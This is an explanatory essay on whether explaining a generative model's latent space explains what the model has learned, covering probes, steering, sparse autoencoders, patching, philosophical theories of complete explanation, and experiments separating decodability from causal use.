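# Does explaining a generative model's latent space explain everything the model has learned, and how can such claims be tested?

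## What is a generative model's latent space, and what does explaining it involve?

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new data, such as images, text or sound, resembling its training data. To turn a random draw or a written prompt into an output, the model uses vectors (lists of numbers) that nobody labelled and that never appear in the data. A vector from which the model produces its output is called a latent code. The latent space is the set of all latent codes the model can use, along with its distances and directions. Nearby codes often give similar outputs. In a model that generates images of simple rooms, moving steadily in one direction might turn the walls from red to blue and change nothing else. Labelling that direction "wall colour" might then seem to explain one piece of the model.

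How much the label explains depends partly on where in the model it sits. Write $z$ for the code that goes in, $h$ for the activations (the values that internal units or layers take on a given input) and $x$ for the output:

$$z \rightarrow h_1 \rightarrow h_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow x$$

Researchers use "latent space" to mean either the space of input codes $z$ or the space of activations $h$ at some internal layer. The term extends to $h$ because the later layers work from $h$ much as the whole model works from $z$. The arrows stand for computations, which the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carry out. A map of the codes does not automatically describe those computations.

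### Four kinds of generative model

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image $x$ and gives a range of codes $z$ that could have produced it; the decoder takes a code and gives back an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

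The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second is a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's codes are from a standard bell curve $p(z)$. Because the penalty makes the codes of real images roughly follow this curve, one can generate a new image by drawing a random $z$ from the curve and running the decoder alone.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has no encoder. A generator turns random noise $z$ into an image in a single pass, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given image came from the training data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and adjusting the generator to make them wrong. When Goodfellow's team moved in a straight line from one $z$ to another,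 the generator produced a row of handwritten digits in which a 1 turns into a 5. They warned, though, that badly balanced training can send many different values of $z$ to the same output, in which case distances between those values mean very little.

Diffusion models generate an image in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added noise to training images and trained a network to predict the noise. They then generated images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each of 1,000 steps. Every intermediate stage is technically a latent, but it is not compressed, since it has as many numbers as the image itself. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a smaller space. An autoencoder first learns to shrink images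 to compact codes and restore them. The diffusion network then denoises a code instead of an image, with vectors computed from the text prompt fed into its intermediate layers, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished code into pixels. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes this as the standard architecture for image generation. At least three parts of it could be called its latent space: the starting noise, the compact code as it changes from step to step, and the activations inside the denoising network. *DreamReader* (2026), which presents a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, notes that researchers often study one component in isolation. An explanation of an image generator's "latent space" therefore usually covers one part of it.

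A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats. There is no single $z$ at the start, so Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, define a language model's latent space as the collection of its hidden states, which are activations in the second sense above. They also note that training an image autoencoder to reconstruct pictures gives a fairly smooth space, where points between two codes decode to sensible in-between pictures. Next-token prediction puts no explicit constraint on the geometry, so intuitions from image codes may fail for text. The four families also overlap. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by diffusion but uses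 mostly the same transformer architecture as ordinary language models. The researchers struggled to get good results on its intermediate layers from a common tool that converts a language model's hidden layers into word predictions.

### What researchers find there, and with what tools

The commonest finding is a direction. One way to get it is with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that probes are often logistic regressions, which have the form

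$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 and the weights $w$ pick out a direction in the space of $h$. If the probe does well on examples it has not met, the property is decodable. In a speech recognition system, according to Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, probes on the decoder's activations predicted with up to 93.4% accuracy whether the system was inventing words.

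Subtraction gives a direction too. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes taking a language model's activations on positive text and subtracting those on negative text. The difference $v$ is a candidate direction for sentiment, and adding it back while the model runs is steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. A probe leaves the model alone, whereas steering is an intervention, a deliberate change to activations made to see how the output changes.

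Activations can also form clusters or curved surfaces rather than straight lines. Cirillo and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning, extra training meant to reduce harmful outputs, separates a model's activations on harmful prompts from those on benign ones. Yu and colleagues call the latent space of image generators a manifold, a surface that looks flat up close but can bend over longer distances. Bending might matter for a property like orientation. A picture of a heart rotated through a full circle ends where it started, so its orientation is naturally represented by a closed loop, and no single direction can correspond to further rotation all the way around.

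Single neurons are a poor place to look for any of this. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, and one neuron then responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A feature here is a direction (or a small subspace) proposed as one meaningful variable. In the version that Cirillo and colleagues give, the autoencoder computes feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

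$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, where the first term favours an accurate copy and the second favours few active features. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, and the features do not account for the difference $h - \hat{h}$. In image diffusion models, researchers have found features tied to unwanted concepts and multiplied them by a negative number during generation to keep those concepts out of the pictures. This works only if the learned features include the concept, and Cirillo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees they do.

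A circuit is a larger object, a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. Finding one takes interventions. Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, $h \leftarrow 0$ or $h \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[h]$. Patching replaces the activation on one input $a$ with the activation on another input $b$:

$$h(a) \leftarrow h(b)$$

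Cirillo's team demonstrated patching on a sound classifier, where the operation is the same as in a generative model. While the classifier processed a recording of rain, they replaced the activation of one module in the first block with the activation that module had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction flipped. Patching the corresponding module in either of the next two blocks also flipped it. Patching can also show where to steer. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of sentiment in language models, used it to find the most influential layer and took its steering direction from that layer.

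To find a circuit, the same team used a six-layer autoencoder that reconstructs small photographs. They used gradients to estimate how much zeroing each layer would change the reconstruction error, instead of ablating the layers one by one. Layers 1, 5 and 6 scored well above the others, so the team chose those three as the circuit. The circuit is very coarse, and its boundary was a choice, since keeping the top two or top four layers would have given a different circuit.

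### Naming a latent dimension by varying it

The simplest way to explain a latent space is to change one number in the code, look at the images that come out, and name what changed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*. They trained VAEs with six latent dimensions on three sets of simple images. One set, 3dshapes, shows an object in a room and varies in exactly six ways: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. For each latent dimension, they moved the number from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.6, held the other five fixed, and decoded the results into a row of eleven images. They then gave the row to GPT-4-vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and asked what was changing.

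They asked GPT-4-vision several times and measured how similar its answers were. If the average similarity fell below 0.7434, a threshold they had fitted to human judgements of which rows showed a clear pattern, the program returned "No clear explanation". In their worked example on 3dshapes, it returned this for two of the six dimensions. For another dimension, GPT-4-vision wrongly described a change in background colour when the orientation of the wall was changing.

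Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of that sort, but another problem has less to do with visual perception. Some latent dimensions are entangled, meaning that one number changes two or more things at once, and GPT-4-vision typically named only one of those things. A label can therefore be true, and the answers behind it consistent, even when it describes only part of what the dimension does.

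Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, extended the method to diffusion models, where there is no short list of numbers to turn one at a time. They moved the code along a chosen direction $z_i$ instead:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \gamma\,[G(z+z_i) - G(z)]$$

where $G$ is the diffusion decoder and $\gamma$ sets the size of the move. They also gave the labelling model a hint. For models meant to keep their latent variables independent, it received two rows of images, made by moving along the same direction from different starting points, with a prompt saying that both rows show the same pattern of change. On a diffusion model of celebrity faces, the overlap between GPT-4o's labels and descriptions by human annotators (on a measure called ROUGE-L, here scaled to 100) rose from 3.54 to 35.27 with the full method, but only to 4.17 without the hint. So the labels depended heavily on an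 assumption about the latent space that somebody had supplied in advance. And the score measures agreement with people who looked at the same pictures. A perfect score would mean that the labeller sees what people see, which is some way from knowing how the network makes the change happen.

### Four claims

The claim that a model's latent space "encodes wall colour" could mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before.

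The weakest claim is that the information is present, so that one can work out the colour of the wall from the code. Probes test this, as do newer systems that answer questions about activations in plain language. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) presents one such system, which could describe the content of the final image from a diffusion model's early denoising steps.

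The next claim is that the model uses the information, so that the painted wall depends on it. A property can be decodable without affecting the output, so testing this claim requires interventions.

A researcher may also claim that the explanation omits nothing important. The researcher then has to state what the explanation is meant to cover, since an account that is complete for wall colour may be useless for shadows. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that good reconstruction scores alone do not establish that an explanation is complete.

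The last and broadest claim is that the account covers everything the model has learned. For the model of rooms, the account would have to cover the weights that turn a code into a wall with a floor under it, and what the model would do with codes nobody has tried.

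## What would make an explanation complete?

Suppose a generator turns a code $z$ into a photograph of a face, and researchers find a direction $v$ in the activations $h$ of one layer that they label "smile". Steering along $v$ makes the face smile, and the smile widens as the strength $\alpha$ grows. The label is useful, but it is far from a complete account of how the generator makes smiles. It is harder to say what a complete account would contain.

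The full list of weights, with the rules for combining them, is one candidate because it omits nothing. Anyone with a computer can use it to calculate every pixel from $z$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the record of such a calculation on a single input the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. But they note that it is usually a poor explanation, neither concise nor illuminating. Someone who read all the multiplications would still not know why the cheeks rise when the mouth widens.

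If completeness meant only that nothing was missing, every network would have a complete explanation as soon as its training ended, because its weights would count as one. This is the triviality problem. A useful standard has to specify what is being explained and require that someone can understand the explanation. Philosophers of science met the same problem in physics and biology, where a description of every molecule would omit nothing but explain little.

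### An ideal text and its fragments

In *Probability, explanation, and information*, Railton (1981) proposed that every event has an "ideal explanatory text" containing all the causes and laws that bear on why it happened. Nobody writes such texts; scientists instead offer explanatory information, which is anything that reduces uncertainty about what the ideal text contains. On this view, the label "smile" is a small fragment of the ideal text for a particular smile, and a better explanation is a longer or better chosen fragment.

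One objection is that a text nobody has read cannot account for what people understand. The generator strengthens this objection, because researchers have nearly the whole text at the lowest level and still do not understand the smile. A defender can reply that the text's purpose is to determine which information is relevant, not to be read, and that people's interests determine which part of it they ask for. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that Railton's idea could in this way supply what purely interest-based theories of explanation lack. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the text would be enough to explain the smile.

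### Which details count

The "new mechanists", a group of philosophers who mostly study biology, say that explaining something means describing the organised parts whose interactions produce it. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver distinguished two kinds of unfinished description: a mechanism schema, which is abstract but which people know how to fill in, and a mechanism sketch, which has gaps that nobody can yet fill. An example of a sketch is "The direction $v$ is active, and later layers somehow turn that into a smile."

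Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's famous model of how a nerve cell fires gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane, but it did not specify the molecules that open and close them. Craver therefore called it a sketch, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Arnon Levy disagreed. In a passage that Kohar quotes in *mechanistic explanatory texts*, he complains that mechanists have left no room for the explanatory benefits of omitting detail on purpose. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists' account needs further constraints, such as on which parts to name. In the generator, the parts could be units, layers or directions, and "describe the mechanism" does not specify which.

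Craver and David Kaplan answered the charge about detail in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast, namely why $P$ occurs rather than $P'$. On their view, the complete mechanism is the set of "all and only the factors constitutively relevant to P versus ...". A constitutively relevant factor is, roughly, a working part of the system. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, offer a four-step procedure for finding these factors, as an ideal rather than a laboratory routine. For the question "why is this face smiling rather than neutral?", the procedure would go as follows.

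1. Identify the mechanism that produced the smiling face.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a neutral face.
3. Among those, find the one most similar to the mechanism in step 1.
4. List the differences between these two, keeping only those that all the neutral mechanisms share.

The explanation can leave out whatever sets the hair colour, since neutral faces can have any hair colour. The rest might be as short as "the coordinate along $v$ was above 2 rather than below it".

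An explanation that cites a "smile direction" is abstract, since a direction is spread over many units and countless patterns of activation have the same coordinate along it. Krickel and colleagues argue that abstract terms can belong in a finished explanation. If they are right, "smile direction" need not be a placeholder for a list of units. Their example is a study of why some people with Alzheimer's disease show cognitive deficits and others do not. The proposed explanation is that the best-connected regions of the brain have lost more of their connections in people with deficits. Listing every connection in every patient would add nothing, because the loss of connectedness is what the affected brains have in common. Krickel and colleagues grant that the evidence is so far correlational, but their point about abstraction does not depend on this.

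A more serious difficulty is deciding where an explanation should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if every factor that makes some difference is relevant, an explanation in terms of molecules would have to continue down to quantum mechanics. By the same standard, an explanation of the generator would have to include tiny rounding errors, since they change faint details of the picture. Craver and Kaplan can reply that an explanation of why the generator produced a smile rather than a neutral mouth can leave out rounding errors, because they almost never make that difference.

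The reply works, but it depends heavily on the choice of contrast. The generator's weights are identical in the smiling run and the neutral run, so the four steps exclude them. To include them, a researcher would have to ask a different question, such as why this generator turns the code into a smile when an untrained copy does not. An explanation can therefore be complete for a contrast between two codes and still leave out what training put into the weights.

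Baetu (2015) observes in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* that mechanists require an explanation to include all the relevant features but don't specify how anyone could show that it does. He suggests building a mathematical model from the parts in the explanation and simulating it to see whether they suffice to produce the phenomenon.

### Difference-makers and what-if questions

Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), starts instead with every causal influence on an event, stated as premises from which the event can be deduced. He then removes or weakens each premise as far as he can while the event still follows. The premises that remain describe only the difference-makers. In explaining why a window broke, "the rock was moving at 14.2 metres per second" weakens to "the rock was moving fast enough". In the smile example, "the coordinate along $v$ was 2.71" weakens to "the coordinate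 along $v$ was above 2".

Strevens's view also allows useful falsehoods, as long as they concern things that make no difference. For instance, a researcher can pretend that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly if the reconstruction error never affects whether the face smiles.

But the weakening can go too far. "A rock hit the window or a sonic boom did" is even weaker, and the window still breaks. Strevens blocks this by requiring the alternatives to be close to one another in their fundamental physics. Critics find the requirement vague, and Angela Potochnik adds that it fits scientific practice badly, since ecologists apply the same predator–prey equations to very different animals. Strevens replies that scientists may take the underlying differences for granted, as part of a "framework", which gives them an acceptable but shallower explanation.

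The same dispute applies to the generator, which might produce closed-lip smiles by one mechanism and toothy smiles by another. Under Strevens's rule, someone who found both mechanisms would have two explanations of smiling and could not make them one by joining them with an "or". Distances between activation patterns are easy to measure, but someone would still have to decide how close two patterns must be to count as the same mechanism.

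James Woodward instead ties explanation to intervention. To explain why $E$ has the value it has, we need the actual value of $C$ and a relation $E = f(C)$ that holds under at least some interventions on $C$. We can then use the relation to answer what-if questions about how $E$ would have differed if $C$ had been different. In the example, $C$ is the coordinate along $v$ and $E$ is the width of the smile. Such relations usually hold only within a limited range. Hooke's law, $F = -kX$, stops describing a spring that is stretched too far, and adding too much of $v$ may ruin the face instead of widening the smile.

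For Woodward, an explanation is deeper if it lets us answer more what-if questions about the same thing. Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling stone more deeply than Galileo's law because it also predicts how the stone would fall on a heavier planet. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law of gases covers more cases but adds nothing to the explanation of gas pressure. Similarly, adding "age" and "hair colour" to a catalogue of latent directions makes it longer but doesn't deepen the explanation of smiling unless those directions affect the smile.

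Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have objected that the lowest level will always win by this measure. The list of weights answers every question that the smile direction answers, and millions more besides, such as what would happen if one particular weight doubled. So the triviality problem comes back. Woodward's later work suggests a reply, which is that coarse variables can "screen off" fine ones. Split the activations into $c = v \cdot h$, the coordinate along the smile direction, and $r$, everything else. If the width of the smile $s$ satisfies

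$$s(c, r) \approx g(c)$$

for every $r$ that occurs, then anyone who knows $c$ learns nothing more about the smile from $r$, and may leave it out. I find no better reply to the triviality problem in this literature, because it turns the question of what one may omit into something that experiments can settle. If the same $c$ gives a broad smile on a face seen from the front and a faint one on a face seen from the side, the smile direction has failed and the explanation needs another variable.

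### Complete at one level

An explanation can also cover one level of a system completely and leave out the others. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyse a system that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level is what the system computes and why. In this case, it produces faces like those in the training data, in which wide mouths go with raised cheeks. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level is the matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out. Researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level, which is why the list of weights is complete there, but that doesn't mean they know anything about the other two levels.

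An answer at one level also doesn't determine the answer at another. Two generators could produce identical faces by different steps. Working from a lower level to a higher one may be hard too, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the problem to deriving thermodynamics from particle physics. Because an explanation can match a model's outputs but get the steps wrong, they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate stages also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer. A program that pasted smiles onto neutral faces might be behaviourally faithful to a generator, but it wouldn't be explanatorily faithful.

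### Conditions for explaining a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go on to define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal causes. It has to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails, though it describes a chain of causes.
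- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. The bare label "smile" fails because it skips everything between $h$ and the picture.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

Under a strict reading of the first condition, a model-level explanation of a diffusion model covers the denoising network but not the loop that runs it repeatedly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations have limited explanatory power for complicated systems, and suggest that a separate field could study system-level explanations.

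The second condition raises the question of how anyone could know that a feature is real. They answer with an old argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the truth. This argument has some force, but much less when an incompatible explanation predicts the activations equally well.

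All this assumes that people could understand a valid explanation if they had one, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle could be false if models use what they call alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. For example, the generator might have no variable for smiling, only one that mixes mouth shape, lighting and camera height in a way nobody could describe intelligibly.

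They state the principle as a conjecture and offer no argument that it is true. It also risks being empty, because a person with unlimited time and notebooks could "understand" the list of weights. To avoid this, they expect the length of a good explanation to grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. The list of weights fails that test, so the conjecture is substantive. But they leave the "suitable class" undefined, and until somebody defines it, nobody can prove or refute the principle.

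Validity is a minimum requirement. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect "explanatory virtues" for choosing between valid explanations, which are properties they take to be signs of truth. Below, $E$ is the explanation and $x$ is the data.

| Virtue | What it means | In the smile example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High $P(x \mid E)$ for data already seen | Fits the faces examined so far |
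| Fruitfulness | High $P(x \mid E)$ for later data | Fits faces from new codes |
| Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions | Gives the width of the smile, not just "the mouth changes" |
| Prior probability | Likely given background theory | Fits what is known about similar generators |
| Descriptiveness and power | Explains single observations, actual or expected | Accounts for each smile taken alone |
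| Co-explanation and unification | Explains observations jointly, actual or expected | Uses the same parts for smiles and frowns |
| Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Does not make $v$ both necessary and unnecessary |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program | Needs one direction, not 400 |
| Hard to vary | Small edits make it worse | No spare exceptions to absorb failures |
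| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks | Derives the direction from how generators learn |
| Falsifiability | Makes testable predictions | Removing $v$ should remove the smile |
| Causal-mechanistic character | Gives the steps from cause to effect | Follows the smile through each layer |

They treat the last two as essential, and simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations. Completeness is not on their list of virtues, but it has its own formal definition in their discussion of circuits. They are wary of completeness in the sense of a full inventory, and wonder whether cataloguing every feature in a latent space is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved.

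The trouble with a list like this is that the virtues conflict. Accuracy usually costs simplicity, and simplicity has several measures that can rank explanations differently. Counting a sparse autoencoder's active features favours different explanations from counting the bits needed to describe them. Being hard to vary does not settle the matter either. They define it as a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

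where $k$ is a measure of complexity. "Local" means that the comparison is only with slightly edited versions of the same explanation, so a short, rough one and a long, exact one could both pass. Their answer is to look for explanations that no rival beats on accuracy and simplicity at once. This removes the bad ones. Choosing among the rest depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who wants to guarantee that a generator never produces a certain kind of image needs more precision than someone who wants a slider for smiles. They cite a maxim of Dmitry Vaintrob's, that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

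### A working definition

An explanation is complete, then, only relative to a target, and the target has four parts. For the smile they might be:

- a phenomenon, such as how the width of the smile depends on the code;
- a range of inputs, such as codes that give adult faces seen from the front;
- a level of description, such as directions in the activations of each layer;
- a tolerance, such as two pixels of error in the width of the mouth.

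The level of description divides the computation into stages, from the code to the phenomenon. At each stage $i$, let $c_i$ be what the explanation includes and $r_i$ what it omits. The explanation is complete for its target if, at every stage and for all inputs in the range,

$$|c_{i+1}(c_i, r_i) - c_{i+1}(c_i, r_i')| \le \varepsilon_i$$

where $r_i'$ is any other value that the omitted part takes within the range, and the allowances $\varepsilon_i$ are small enough to keep the final error within the tolerance. In words, changing what the explanation omits, while holding fixed what it includes, makes no difference that matters. This is Woodward's screening off, applied at every stage so that the chain has no gaps.

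An explanation is faithful if it is right about the things it includes, which is separate from whether it is complete. Suppose $v$ is the only thing that affects the smile, but the researchers think the smile widens steadily with $\alpha$ when it actually levels off. Their explanation includes everything that matters but describes it wrongly. If they were instead right about $v$ but had missed a second direction that also produces smiles, their explanation would be faithful but incomplete.

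An explanation is minimal if moving any part of it from $c_i$ to $r_i$ would break the condition. The list of weights is complete for any phenomenon in the generator, because it leaves $r_i$ empty, but it is far from minimal for the smile. Even a minimal explanation may be too complex for people to understand. If smiles depended on 400 directions that nobody could name, an explanation that included all 400 could be complete, faithful and minimal, but nobody could use it to predict a smile without a computer.

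## If a pattern can be read from the latent code, does the model use it?

Suppose a tiny decoder draws a room from two numbers, the brightness of the wall, $a$, and the brightness of the floor, $b$. Its middle layer $h$ has three units, and its output $x$ has two pixels:

$$h = (a, b, a), \qquad x = (2h_1, h_2)$$

A probe on the third unit, $h_3$, predicts the wall's brightness perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. Setting $h_3$ to zero doesn't change the picture, while setting $h_1$ to zero turns the wall black. Because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are equal on every input, recorded activations can't show which one the decoder uses. Large networks have plenty of room for unused copies like $h_3$. In a transformer, each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it, so information can stay there after the last layer that uses it.

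The reverse can happen too. Take a network with two units, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the other, and let the output be their product:

$$y = u_1 u_2$$

Knowing that $u_1 = +1$ leaves the two output values equally likely, so a probe on $u_1$ alone does no better than chance. The same is true of $u_2$. Yet flipping either unit always reverses the output. A logistic-regression probe on both units also fails, because its best weights are zero, but a probe that could multiply its inputs would succeed. Whether something is decodable therefore always depends on the kind of probe used.

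### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. The first rung is association (does $A$ go with $B$?), the second is intervention (does changing $A$ change $B$?), and the third is the counterfactual (in this case, would changing $A$ have changed $B$?). Evidence on one rung does not support a claim on the next. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models that refuse harmful requests.

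| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
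| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt; which change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

A probe tests whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is the model's behaviour. An intervention tests whether $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$ differs from $p(y)$, where "do" means that the researcher sets $h$ to $\tilde{h}$ rather than observing it. The two tests can give different results when something earlier affects both $h$ and $y$. In the decoder above, $a$ affects both $h_3$ and the wall, so $h_3$ predicts the wall even though setting $h_3$ does not change it.

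Many common findings belong on a lower rung of the ladder than their wording suggests. Joshi and colleagues place sparse autoencoder features, and the descriptions that language models write for them, on the first rung and circuits found by ablation on the second. They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Their view is more reasonable for counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had classed the request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to that.

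### Information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers often say that a model "represents" a property, which sounds stronger than saying that the property is decodable. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three conditions for representing a property and proposes a test for each.

The first condition is that the activations carry information about the property. Finding a successful probe is enough to show this. The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is

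$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once $h$ is known. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a good deal of information.

The second condition is that the model uses the information for its task. To test this, a researcher removes the information from the activations, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural moves them to 50% each, that is good evidence that the model uses it. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence, even if it made the answer worse, since both verbs are singular.

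Harding requires the removal to work against every plausible probe, because the same information can be stored in more than one place. Someone who zeroed $h_3$ in the toy decoder and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the decoder doesn't use the wall's brightness, because the decoder uses the copy in $h_1$. In practice, researchers can train only some of the plausible probes and check that they all get worse. They also can't test every other property, so they have to choose which ones to hold fixed.

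The third condition is that the activations could get the property wrong. Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting that error should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against this requirement on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. That is a reasonable objection to the definition, but the test is still a good way to explain individual mistakes.

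### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one network. The network was a classifier, but the same tests apply to a generator. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token, which changes from layer to layer. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token.

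The researchers used pairs of images, such as an image of objects A and B and a copy with B removed. They patched tokens from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see whether the answer changed between 1 and 2. Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

In the middle layers, moving A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images and the probes could decode the count only weakly from tokens like this one. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy on object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token were already about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

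The object tokens in the final layers are much like $h_3$, a copy that comes too late to affect the output. The CLS token in the middle layers probably has no effect because later layers are still writing to it. The middle-layer object tokens seem to carry something less precise than the count. When Huang and Chang removed two of three objects and patched in the remaining object's token from the full image, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. They call their account of how the count moves through the network preliminary. A more flexible probe might also find more information in those middle tokens, as it would in the product network.

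### Reasoning in hidden states

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. Latent reasoning models instead feed their own hidden state back in as the next input several times, then answer. Earlier studies found suggestive patterns in these states, which researchers call latent thoughts. When a model called Coconut had to follow links through a graph, its latent thoughts seemed to hold several branches at once and then settle on the right one, like a breadth-first search. In another model, CODI, researchers could decode the intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts.

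Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, along with controls. One control used Coconut's training schedule but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed "pause" tokens, so it had no feedback. It showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut and produced correct intermediate results more often than CODI did. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the training schedule, and its search pattern was reversed. The feedback was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern.

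The team then removed the latent thoughts at test time. The figures are percentages of correct answers, before and after removal.

| Model | Graph task | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed-up schedule | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |

Coconut barely relied on its thoughts in the graph task, where they looked most like a search, but depended on them heavily in arithmetic. The mixed-up version did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, but not when the team repeated the experiment with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B.

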